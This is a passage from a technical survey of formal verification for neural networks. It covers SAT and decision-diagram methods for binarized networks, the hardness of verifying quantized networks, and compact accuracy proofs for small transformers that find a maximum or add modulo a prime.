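| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Since "not C" equals 1 − C, adding 1 to both sides of the condition gives

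A + B + (not C) ≥ 2

The neuron therefore outputs 1 when at least two of these three statements are true: A is on, B is on, C is off. Every binarized neuron reduces to a count like this. Trained neurons also contain real-valued constants, but these only move the threshold. The sum is always a whole number, so a threshold of 0.52 has the same effect as a threshold of 1.

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, used these facts to translate a whole network into a logic formula without any approximation. The formula consists of clauses, all of which must be true. If y is the neuron's output, then y = 1 means that no two of the three statements are both false:

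(not y or A or B), (not y or A or not C), (not y or B or not C)

And y = 0 means that no two of them are both true:

(y or not A or not B), (y or not A or C), (y or not B or C)

Six clauses are enough here, but a neuron that requires 50 of 100 statements to be true would need about 10²⁹ clauses of the first kind alone. Narodytska and colleagues avoid this by adding variables that keep a running count. The variable r(i, j) means "at least j of the first i statements are true". It is true if r(i − 1, j) is true, or if r(i − 1, j − 1) and statement i are both true. The 100-input neuron then needs only about 5,000 extra variables.

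### Searching for a violation

A SAT solver searches for values that make every clause true. To verify a property, one gives the solver clauses that encode all the neurons, limit the input, and require a wrong answer. As with Reluplex, any solution gives a counterexample, and the property holds if no solution exists.

The solver gives one variable a trial value and works out what follows. For example, if y must be 1 and A is 0, the clauses force B to be 1 and C to be 0. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it backs up and, like NeuralSAT, rules out the combination of values that caused it.

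Narodytska and colleagues tested this on handwritten-digit classifiers with 500 hidden neurons in four layers. They checked local robustness when every pixel could change by up to 1, 3 or 5 gray levels. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. With a 300-second limit, the solver settled 180 of 200 problems about ordinary digits for changes of one level. On digits with photographs in the background, it settled 191 of 200 for changes of one level but only 104 for changes of up to five, and just 3 of those 104 were proofs of robustness. The same encoding can express whether two networks agree on every possible input, but the experiments covered only robustness.

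Three years later, in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) made such checks much faster by changing both the solver and the networks. Their solver, MiniSatCS, keeps each neuron as a single rule and counts how many of that rule's statements are true or false so far, so it doesn't need the extra clauses. This change alone made it more than 100 times as fast as the unmodified solver.

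The changes to training had an even larger effect. Removing connections makes a network easier to verify. An existing method removed 81% of the connections in a small digit classifier but only 16% of those in the first layer. Jia and Rinard's method removed 84% overall and 91% in the first layer. The average solving time on 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, while accuracy fell from 97.59% to 97.35%. For a larger classifier, they also penalized high thresholds during training, so that a few inputs would often be enough to determine a neuron's output. This reduced the average solving time from more than 40 minutes to 0.005 seconds and lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

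The table compares Jia and Rinard's larger binarized networks with real-valued networks of the same design, using results they took from Xiao and colleagues. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Average time per image (seconds) | Accuracy on original images | Proved correct under every allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Binarized | 0.11 | 97.46% | 91.68% |
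| | Real-valued | 157 | 98.95% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Binarized | 0.12 | 96.36% | 77.59% |
| | Real-valued | 204 | 97.54% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Binarized | 0.18 | 47.35% | 30.49% |
| | Real-valued | 366 | 61.41% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Binarized | 0.18 | 35.00% | 22.55% |
| | Real-valued | 422 | 42.81% | 19.8% |

The binarized networks were always less accurate on the original images. They had higher proved accuracy for the larger changes, at least partly because the verifier for real-valued networks timed out on 24.1% of the MNIST problems and 5.4% of the CIFAR-10 problems. None of the binarized problems timed out, so their figures are exact. On MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, the binarized network classified 87.90% of the images correctly under a standard attack, about 10 percentage points more than the true figure, because the attack missed some of the changes that cause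 errors.

The sums inside a binarized network are whole numbers, so rounding cannot invalidate these proofs as long as the deployed network uses the same whole-number thresholds as the solver.

The solver can still have bugs. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, therefore built a solver that writes out a proof, along with a checker that they formally verified down to its machine code. Of their 960 robustness test problems, 125 had no counterexample and so required a proof. The solver proved all 125, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs within the time limit. The best earlier combination of solver and checker managed 77. While developing the checker, the researchers found a bug in their solver that ordinary testing had missed.

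### Counting without listing

A solver can stop at the first violation, so its answer doesn't distinguish a network that fails on one input from a network that fails on half of them. A decision diagram can give the number. It reads the inputs one at a time and takes a different path depending on each value. For the three-input neuron, a diagram can have four nodes:

1. Read C. If it is 0, go to node 2. If it is 1, go to node 3.
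2. Read A. If it is 1, output 1. If it is 0, go to node 4.
3. Read A. If it is 0, output 0. If it is 1, go to node 4.
4. Read B and output its value.

Counting the inputs that give 1 starts at the end of the diagram. Node 4 outputs 1 for half of the inputs that reach it. For node 2 the share is the average of 1 and ½, which is ¾, and for node 3 it is the average of 0 and ½, which is ¼. For node 1 it is the average of ¾ and ¼, which is ½, so four of the eight inputs give 1, as the truth table confirms. The calculation visits each node once, so the work depends on the size of the diagram and not on the number of inputs.

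A diagram stays small when different paths can share nodes, as nodes 2 and 3 share node 4. After the first i inputs, a neuron's output depends only on their weighted sum and the remaining inputs. If the weights are +1 or −1, that sum can take only i + 1 values. A neuron with 256 inputs therefore needs at most 1 + 2 + … + 256 = 32,896 nodes.

With real-valued weights, almost every combination of inputs can produce a different total. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) studies networks that have such weights but whose inputs and neuron outputs are 0 or 1, so they are still Boolean functions. One of its examples, a neuron with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and a threshold of 0.52, has the truth table above. But the best general limit on the size of a diagram for such a neuron with n inputs is proportional to 2^(n/2), which is 2¹²⁸ for 256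 inputs.

To measure how weight precision affects the size of the compiled diagram, Shi and colleagues trained a single neuron with 256 inputs to tell images of 0 from images of 1. They rounded its weights to a fixed number of decimal digits before compiling it. The neuron was about 97.8% accurate with one digit and 98.6% with two. The diagram grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory.

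### Two classifiers compared on 2²⁵⁶ images

Shi and colleagues compile a whole network by compiling each neuron and then combining the results according to the network's wiring. They use sentential decision diagrams, which are more general than ordinary decision diagrams and can be exponentially smaller. Combining two of them takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, so the diagrams can still become unmanageably large after many combinations.

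Their networks distinguished between two digits in 16 × 16 images. A 3 × 3 filter produced a 7 × 7 grid of values, a second filter reduced this to 3 × 3, and a single neuron gave the answer. Each first-layer neuron takes only nine pixels as input, so its truth table has just 512 rows, which makes compilation easier. A network that distinguished 0 from 1 with 98.74% accuracy compiled to a diagram with 5,900 nodes. Shi and colleagues don't report how long compilation took.

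They then trained two networks of the same design, starting from different random weights, to distinguish 1 from 2. They defined an image's robustness as the smallest number of pixel flips that changes the answer.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness over all 2²⁵⁶ images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
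| Average robustness over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |

The averages over all images are exact, and the three-input neuron shows how to compute them. Of the four inputs that give an output of 1, only A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 still gives 1 after any single flip, so it has a robustness of 2 and the other three have a robustness of 1. The four inputs that give 0 follow the same pattern, so the average robustness over all eight is 10/8 = 1.25. For a large network, the program builds a diagram of the inputs whose output stays the same after any one flip, then of those whose output stays the same after any two flips, and so on until none are left. It counts the inputs in each diagram without listing them.

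### When almost no pattern is a realistic image

An average over all 2²⁵⁶ patterns weights each one equally, and nearly all of them look like static. Even if 2¹⁰⁰ of them were recognizable digits, they would make up only about 10⁻⁴⁷ of the domain, so a network could misclassify every digit without visibly changing the average. A lower bound on accuracy that weighted all patterns equally would be just as uninformative.

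Network 1 needs an average of 11.77 flips over all patterns but only 4.47 on test images, so the exact figure overstates its robustness on realistic images by a factor of 2.6. Both averages rank Network 1 as more robust than Network 2, but two networks are too few to establish that the rankings generally agree.

Exact statements about all patterns are more useful when they reveal a fault in the network. For one test image of a 0, Shi and colleagues found three white pixels that guarantee the answer "0" whatever the other 253 pixels are. This rule covers 2²⁵³ images, an eighth of the domain. Some of those images look like a 1, and Shi and colleagues drew one that the network classified as a 0. The network's 98.74% test accuracy did not reveal this fault.

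One can also limit the count to patterns near a realistic image. About 9 billion patterns differ from a given 256-pixel image in at most five pixels, and checking them all at a million per second would take two and a half hours. If up to ten pixels can differ, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ patterns, which would take more than 9,000 years at that rate.

Yang and colleagues counted violations of this kind approximately. Their program adds random conditions, each requiring that an odd (or even) number of randomly chosen bits be on. Each condition removes about half of the violations. Once few enough remain, the program counts them and doubles the count once for each condition. In the three-input example, four inputs give 1. The condition "exactly one of A and B is on" leaves two of them, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The condition "A is on" leaves three, so the estimate is 6. With the settings that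 Yang and colleagues used, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count.

Their program produced an estimate and a checked certificate for 827 of the 960 problems, compared with 41 for the previous method. The exact counter Ganak finished 424 of the problems, and PBCount, also an exact counter, finished none. When it did not have to write proofs, Yang and colleagues' solver could determine whether a violation existed for each of the 960 problems, taking at most 75 seconds per problem.

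### Why a finite domain can still be hard

Most networks on small devices use more than one bit per value, typically 4 to 8. The domain is still finite, but rounding is coarser than in floating point and can more easily invalidate a proof about the real-valued network. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give the example

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

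with the requirement that the output be at least 2.7. At x₁ = 0.749 and x₂ = 0.498 the output is 2.745, so the requirement holds. If the computer keeps six binary digits after the point and rounds down, the output is about 2.69, which violates it. Rounding the inputs to the nearest value instead would give 2.75. The verifier therefore has to model exactly how the device rounds.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying quantized networks can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. These problems include all NP problems, such as verifying real-valued ReLU networks. Most computer scientists expect that they also include harder ones, but nobody has proved it.

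The proof turns a logical statement with "for every" and "there exists" into a question about a network. A small example is "for every a there exists a b that differs from a", which is true if there is a suitable b for each value of a. One two-bit neuron holds the two values of a, 0 and 1, as 01, and another holds the choice of b for each. The specification requires the two neurons to differ in both positions, so b = 10 is a solution. With k "for every" variables, there are 2ᵏ cases, so each neuron needs 2ᵏ bits.

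The result depends on two conditions. The specification must allow logical operations on whole strings of bits, which Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge is more than most practical specifications need. The problem description must also give each neuron's width as a binary number, so that a few digits can describe a very wide neuron. A puzzle with 100 "for every" variables would need neurons 2¹⁰⁰ bits wide. If the width is fixed at 8 bits, one can write out a violating input and check it by running the network, so the problem is in NP. The theorem therefore does little to explain why verifiers are slow on quantized networks with ordinary widths, although Henzinger and colleagues present it as part of the explanation.

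The same researchers made verification of such networks much faster. They used interval bounds to remove impossible cases before passing the problem to a solver, and tested this method on a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters. For changes of one level per pixel, it settled all 99 problems, compared with 92 for the best earlier method. For changes of up to four levels, it settled 54 of 97, compared with one. The bounds also let them simplify the activation functions. Without that simplification, the total number of digit problems solved fell from 318 to 88.

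## A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

A compact proof starts from an explanation of how one particular network gets its answers, whereas the solvers and compilers for binarized networks treat every such network the same way. Gross and colleagues tried this approach on small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. They measured how much using the explanation reduced the computation and weakened the guarantee.

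### The task and the model

The input is a sequence of four tokens, each a whole number from 0 to 63, and the right answer is the largest of them. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 such sequences. Gross and colleagues chose four tokens because that was the longest input for which they could feasibly run the model on every sequence, which let them compare each proved bound with the true accuracy.

The study's 151 models differ only in their random seeds. Each has 8,320 parameters and was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the domain. On average, a model is correct on 99.92% of all sequences and wrong on about 13,000.

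Each model has a single attention layer. Attention gives every token in the sequence a weight, with the four weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average of what the tokens contribute to the output. The output is a list of 64 scores, one for each possible answer, and the highest score wins. Leaving aside the order of the tokens, one can write the whole model as

scores = w₁C(t₁) + w₂C(t₂) + w₃C(t₃) + w₄C(t₄) + D(t₄)

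wᵢ = exp A(t₄, tᵢ) / [exp A(t₄, t₁) + … + exp A(t₄, t₄)]

A, C and D are 64-by-64 tables computed by multiplying the model's weight matrices together. Table A (the "QK circuit") determines how much attention each token gets when t₄ is the final token. Table C (the "OV circuit") determines what a token contributes when it is attended to, and D gives the final token's direct contribution. Two smaller tables describe the effect of each token's position. The formula is exact because the model has only one layer and no ReLUs.

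### How the model finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues examined these tables in one model and then confirmed the pattern in all 151. The entries in table A depend almost entirely on the token that receives the weight, rather than on the final token. Raising a token by 1 raises its entry by about 1.24 on average, which multiplies its weight by e^1.24, or about 3.4.

In the sequence 10, 12, 11, 5, this rule gives 12 about 73% of the weight, 11 about 21%, 10 about 6% and 5 almost none.

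Table C copies tokens, because each token contributes most to its own score, on average about 22 points more than to any other. In the example, 12 gets about 16 points (73% of 22) and 11 gets fewer than 5, so the model answers 12. Copying is unreliable only for the smallest tokens, roughly 0 to 6, which seldom matters because only 2,401 sequences consist entirely of such tokens.

The position tables and table D have small entries. Setting the effect of position on the weights to zero changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

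Ablation is a common way to check an explanation of a network. Researchers replace the part that is unimportant according to the explanation with zeros, averages or random values, and see whether the network still works. For a proof, they must replace that part with the worst values it could take, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". If the answers are still right, the explanation has accounted for everything that matters.

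### Running every input

The first proof is plain enumeration, which uses no explanation and gives the exact accuracy.

Gross and colleagues estimate that checking every sequence takes 2⁴⁷ FLOPs, or about 140 trillion. This looks too high, because it comes to more than 8 million operations per sequence, and running a model with 8,320 parameters on four tokens should take fewer than 100,000. The lower count would put the total at about 2⁴⁰. The savings from the other proofs would then be about a hundred times smaller than reported, but still large.

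### Checking sequences with at most three distinct tokens

The second proof groups the sequences and checks the worst member of each group. To find that member, the proof has to take into account that a formula determines the attention weights. If the weights could take any values, the worst case would put all the weight on the most harmful token and none on the largest. The model would then answer wrongly, so the bound would be 0%.

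For a given wrong answer, a token's "pull" is the number of points it adds to that answer minus the number it adds to the right one. The attention layer favors the right answer if the weighted average of the pulls is negative. Suppose two of the four positions have a combined weight of 10 (before scaling the weights to add up to 1) and a pull of −20. The other two positions can hold token x, with weight 2 and pull 5, or token y, with weight 1 and pull 12.

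| Other two tokens | Weighted average of the pulls |
|---|---|
| y and y | (−200 + 12 + 12) / 12 = −14.7 |
| x and y | (−200 + 10 + 12) / 13 = −13.7 |
| x and x | (−200 + 10 + 10) / 14 = −12.9 |

The mixed sequence lies between the two that repeat a token. Gross and colleagues prove that this always happens and call it a form of convexity. If the model is right with two copies of x and with two copies of y, it must also be right with one of each. The example also shows why the worst token is hard to guess. Token y pulls harder toward the wrong answer, but x does more harm because it takes more weight away from the largest token.

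Applying this result repeatedly reduces every sequence to "pure" sequences, which contain at most three distinct tokens: the largest, the final one and one other. The final token has to stay fixed because it selects the row of table A. The proof considers only two orderings of the tokens, which cover all the others. It assumes the worst case for what the positions add to the output, which loses little precision because those effects are small.

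The proof then counts how many ordinary sequences the pure ones cover. Suppose the largest token is 40, the final token is 20, and two of the other three positions hold tokens below 40. There are 40 candidates for the third token. If the model passes the check for 38 of them, it is correct on every sequence that fills the two positions with tokens from those 38. That covers 3 × 38² = 4,332 of the 3 × 40² = 4,800 sequences in the group, where the factor of 3 counts the positions the 40 can take.

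The proof takes 178,816 checks to cover all the groups, about one for every 94 sequences. Each check is also much faster than running the model, because the program computes the tables once and then looks up the entries. The whole proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) FLOPs. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens.

It proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. About 787,000 sequences per model remain unproved, although the models answer roughly 98% of those correctly.

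The proof counts a sequence only after showing that the model's answer is right, so it establishes more than an average. A user could list the groups of sequences in which the model never fails, and use them to bound the accuracy when some sequences are more common than others. That bound may be poor if the common sequences fall mostly in groups that the proof doesn't cover.

### Replacing tables with approximations

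The cubic proof still goes through almost every combination of largest, final and third token. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give more than 10¹³ combinations. Gross and colleagues therefore devised 100 variants of a "sub-cubic" proof, in which each check involves only two of these tokens. This reduces the number of checks to about 6,300, but each has to cover many more sequences.

To do so, the proof groups all tokens that are well below the largest one and assumes the worst about them. The explanation shows why this can work. In the model that the researchers studied most closely, the largest token usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 points. Another token can favor a wrong answer by about 43 points, but it gets less weight. A token 1 below the largest gets about a third of the weight, which reduces the 43 points to about 13, enough to overturn the lead. For a token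 3 below, only about 1.1 points remain, too few to overturn it.

The proof therefore requires a minimum gap between the largest token and the others, typically from 1 to 5. It counts sequences with a smaller gap as wrong, and these make up about 6.9% of the domain for this model. A separate program has to find suitable gaps, and the simple version that Gross and colleagues used takes longer than running the model on every input. They leave this search out of the proof's FLOP count because anyone who receives the gaps only has to check them.

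Looking at two tokens at a time creates another problem. Suppose the right answer's lead is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and we want to prove it is always positive without trying every combination of x, y and z.

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f when x = 1 | 10 | 0 |
| f when x = 2 | 12 | 1 |
| g when z = 1 | −9 | 1 |
| g when z = 2 | −8 | 2 |

The smallest possible sum is 1, so the lead is always positive. Adding the smallest f to the smallest g doesn't prove this. It gives 0 + (−9) = −9, because it combines an f from the column y = 2 with a g from the column y = 1.

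The "mean+diff" trick moves most of f into the second calculation. The average of f over x is 11 when y = 1 and 0.5 when y = 2. Adding these averages to g gives a minimum of 1.5, at y = 2 and z = 1. The most that f falls below its average is 1, at y = 1. The sum is therefore at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which proves that the lead is positive.

The trick works well when f changes little with x. In the transformer, x is roughly the final token, y the largest token and z the wrong answer. Since the final token hardly affects the weights, averaging over it loses little.

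Further variants avoid computing some of the tables in full. Because the rows of table A are almost identical, two lists of 64 numbers can closely approximate its 4,096 entries. Singular value decomposition, the standard method for finding such lists, splits a table into simple components ordered by size. The largest component of table A is on average about 620 times the size of the next. The proof computes the largest component exactly and uses a worst-case bound for the rest.

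Adding the same amount to every token's entry in a row leaves the weights unchanged, so the remainder matters only through the differences between entries in a row. Gross and colleagues bound these differences with their "max row-diff" trick. Suppose the row (1, −2) multiplies a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (5, 5.5). The entries within those rows differ by 1 and 0.5, so the entries of the result can differ by at most 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. Both entries are actually −7, so the bound is valid but loose.

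### What each proof achieved

The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | FLOPs | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Approximate table A | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Approximate table A without max row-diff | 2²² | 28.4% |
| Approximate table D | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Approximate table D without max row-diff | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |
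| Approximate tables A and D | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Approximate tables A and D without max row-diff | 2²² | 0.0003% |
| Approximate table A, with the least work on its remainder | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| The same, with table D also approximate | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

A model that always answered 63 would be right 6% of the time, so a bound of 0.0003% is vacuous. The bound corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably sequences that repeat a single token four times, since there are 64 of them, the program handles them separately, and the models reliably copy all but about seven tokens.

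The cubic proof loses less than 5 percentage points of accuracy and takes far less computation. The sub-cubic proof loses another 25 points and reduces computation only by a further factor of about 16. Further approximations don't reduce computation on models this small, and some require more than the basic sub-cubic proof. Their only advantage is in how the computation grows, which would matter for a model with far more possible tokens.

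Even there the saving would be limited, because every variant still multiplies out table C in full. Gross and colleagues found no shortcut for it. They suggest this is because they don't understand how the model copies 64 different tokens using lists of only 32 numbers.

### Longer sequences

Running every input is practical for four tokens, so the shorter proofs are more useful for longer sequences. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on sequences of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, including one set with 128 possible tokens instead of 64. They estimated these models' true accuracy by sampling.

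| Tokens in the sequence | Possible values | FLOPs to run every input | Estimated accuracy | FLOPs for the cubic proof | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 2⁵⁴ | 99.9% | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 64 | 2⁸⁶ | 99.9% | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 2⁹⁶ | 99.7% | 2³¹ | 88.2% | 62.2% |
| 20 | 64 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 99.5% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

There are 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible sequences of 20 tokens. Gross and colleagues estimate that running them all would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The cubic proof took less than two minutes. Doubling the number of possible tokens multiplied the computation it needed by eight, as expected from a cubic method.

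This is the clearest advantage over enumeration, which needs 64 times as much computation for each added token. However, the gap between the proved and the true accuracy widens from about 5 percentage points for four tokens to 11 for 20, where the 88.4% bound leaves more than 10³⁵ sequences unproved. Sampling gives a better estimate of average accuracy, but not a proof.

The results also depend on the task. The largest of 20 numbers is still a single token that the model has to find and copy, so the same explanation and nearly the same proof work for every length. A task whose answer depended on many tokens at once would be harder to reduce to sequences with three distinct tokens.

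### How small errors become large bounds

The approximations fail mainly because worst-case errors multiply. Table A is the product of four matrices, two that turn tokens into lists of numbers and two that compare those lists. One can avoid multiplying all four by splitting each matrix into a few main components and a remainder, then bounding the size of the product of the four remainders.

Suppose one matrix multiplies the first number in a list of two by 4 and sets the second to zero, while another sets the first to zero and multiplies the second by 4. Each can stretch a list by a factor of up to 4, so a bound based only on those factors allows their product to stretch it by 16, even though the product is zero. To know that it is zero, one has to multiply the matrices or have some other reason to expect that they don't reinforce each other.

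Gross and colleagues worked this out for the model they studied most closely. The table shows how far apart two entries in one row of the remainder could be, according to different methods. For comparison, raising a token by 1 changes an entry by about 7 on the same scale. These figures are from before the model divides by √32, while the value of 1.24 above is from after that division.

| Method | Largest difference | Equivalent change in a token |
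|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Max row-diff, after removing two components from each matrix | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular value of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norm of each matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) | 2,732 | 390 |

The true error is less than a third of the difference between neighboring tokens, so it hardly affects which token gets the most weight. An error of 97 could make the model confuse tokens that are 13 apart. An error of 2,732 would exceed the range of the table, making it impossible to prove any accuracy bound. When table D was also approximated, using the row-diff method on one matrix at a time reduced this model's proved accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%.

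Every figure in the table is a valid upper limit. The larger limits take less computation because they use less information about how the matrices fit together. A model with more layers would have more products of this kind, and the limits could grow at each one.

If the remainders were random noise, they probably wouldn't reinforce each other much, but a proof cannot rely on probability. Gross and colleagues call such remainders "structureless" and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why their errors don't accumulate.

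To test whether the remainders behave like noise, they also replaced the entries with random values from a similar distribution. The largest difference was then about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The actual value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders still have some structure. The errors are larger for larger tokens. Gross and colleagues suggest that training did not remove these larger errors because a large maximum tends to be further from the next-largest token, so small errors do less harm.

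One response is to give up worst-case guarantees and ask what would happen if the unexplained parts behaved typically. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, is developing this approach. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* presents the approach as an alternative to proofs and includes a draft by Gabriel Wu that applies it to the same model. The result would not be guaranteed as it is with a proof, because the assumption of typical behavior could be wrong.

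### Do shorter proofs reflect better understanding?

Gross and colleagues wanted both to guarantee a network's accuracy and to measure how well people understand it. Their measure of understanding, "unexplained dimensionality", is the number of separate values one would still have to look up in the model after accepting all of the proof's claims about its structure.

The proof that runs every input leaves 64 scores unexplained for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ values in total. The cubic proof treats the model as five tables, three with 64 × 64 entries and two position tables with 64 × 4, so it leaves 12,800 values unexplained, or about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic variants leave between 2¹² and 2¹³. For sequences of 20 tokens, running every input would leave 2¹²⁶ values unexplained, while the cubic proof would still leave about 2¹⁴.

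Across all the proofs, those with fewer unexplained values tend to need less computation. This would be true even if the number of unexplained values captured little of what people mean by understanding, because a proof has to compute or look up any value that the explanation doesn't supply. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence for the measure than it seems.

The comparisons between proofs of similar length are more convincing. The mean+diff trick doubles the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with a proof of about the same length, by using the fact that the model's final token hardly affects the weights. With one of the simpler error bounds, the proved accuracy was also higher for models whose table A had a more dominant main component. When the ratio of the first component to the second was higher by 100, the bound was about 2 percentage points higher relative to the true accuracy. The ratio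 explained about 41% of the variation between models, and between 22% and 42% for the longer sequences. A more accurate explanation therefore seems to give a better bound, though other differences between the models matter at least as much.

Across all the proofs, the pattern reverses, and those that use more of the explanation have worse bounds. They also compress the model more, and each simplification discards details that affect some answers. A low bound therefore doesn't show that an explanation is poor unless one compares it with the bounds of other proofs of about the same length.

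A proof can also reveal something about a model. When Gross and colleagues replaced every row of table D with the average row, the bounds hardly changed, which shows that the direct contribution barely depends on the final token. But they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They had already found the main mechanism by ordinary inspection.

### Limits of the method

Unlike standard transformers, the models have no MLP layers (layers of ReLUs or similar functions that usually follow attention) and no layer normalization, which rescales the lists of numbers between steps. Each model therefore reduces to a few tables and one weighted average. An MLP would apply a nonlinear function to the combined contributions of different tokens, so the convexity argument would no longer apply as it stands. Gross and colleagues planned to extend the method to networks with ReLUs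 that do modular addition.

People devised all 102 proof strategies (running every input, the cubic proof and the 100 sub-cubic variants). The strategies ran without changes on all 151 models and were adapted to longer sequences, so this work need not be repeated for each new model, though it would be for a new task or architecture. Some of the published arguments for the sub-cubic variants are only sketches, and they have not been machine-checked, as some verifiers' proofs now are. For four tokens, running every input is a partial safeguard because it would expose any bound that exceeded the true accuracy.

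The theorems also concern real numbers, while the programs that compute the bounds use floating-point arithmetic. To close this gap, one would have to prove a limit ε on the rounding error in the computed bound and a limit ε′ on how much rounding can change the model's own accuracy. The guarantee for the model that actually runs would then be

accuracy ≥ b − ε − ε′

Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can supply both limits, but they left this for later work. The correction is probably small for these models, but the proof would have to show how few sequences have scores close enough for rounding to matter.

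## Networks that add modulo a prime or compose permutations

The transformers that find the largest of four numbers contain no ReLUs. Two later papers, both co-written by Jason Gross, extended compact proofs to networks with ReLUs. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) covers addition modulo a prime, and *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) covers the composition of permutations.

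Addition modulo p means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. Yip and colleagues used p = 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Each input is a whole number from 0 to 58, so there are 59² = 3,481 possible input pairs.

A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, and composing two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 120² = 14,400 pairs. For each pair, the network has to output the single permutation with the same effect.

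Running a small network on every input takes a few seconds at most for either task. Researchers wrote proofs anyway to test whether they understood how the networks compute their answers.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues discovered in 2023 that a network trained on modular addition places the numbers around a circle. The number a goes to the angle 2πka/59, where k is a whole number. Increasing a by 59 leads back to the same point, so adding angles adds the numbers modulo 59. A network uses several values of k at once, called its key frequencies. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses 12, 18, 21 and 22. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies in similar networks to their random starting weights.

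Yip and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and 512 ReLUs. Attention in these models always gives both numbers a weight of one half, so the model averages the two points on the circle. The average lies in the direction k(a + b)/2 or directly opposite. To get the sum, the model then has to double this angle, which gives the same result in either case. Earlier researchers had run the ReLUs on every input and confirmed that they double the angle, but had not explained how.

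Each ReLU has its own angle φ. It receives a value proportional to cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ), and it changes the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φ). With infinitely many ReLUs spread evenly around the circle, the contributions would add up to an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, so the right answer gets the highest score.

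A real network has finitely many ReLUs, so it approximates the area under the curve with rectangles, one per ReLU. The network's weights set each rectangle's width, and the height of the curve at φ sets its height.

### Bounding the error for all inputs at once

To limit the error of this approximation, Yip and colleagues split each ReLU into two parts:

ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2

The first part is linear, so one can work out its effect for a and b separately, without trying pairs. The error bound concerns |x|. With |x| in place of the ReLU, the curve's slope is at most 2 for any a, b and c, so at a distance d from a ReLU's angle, the top of its rectangle is at most 2d from the curve.

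This adds up to an error of at most w²/2 for a rectangle of width w centered on its angle. One hundred equal rectangles around the circle would have a total error of at most 2π²/100, or about 0.2, while the integral has an average size of about 0.85.

Since this calculation doesn't involve a, b or c, one pass over the ReLUs covers every input. Finding the average size of the integral takes another p steps, so the total time grows with the number of ReLUs plus p. Running the layer on every pair instead takes time that grows with p² times the number of weights. However, the shorter time doesn't include extracting the angles and widths from the network. Yip and colleagues left finding a fast way to check those values against the weights to later work.

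The table gives the errors for the main network as a share of the integral's average size.

| Key frequency | Actual largest error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
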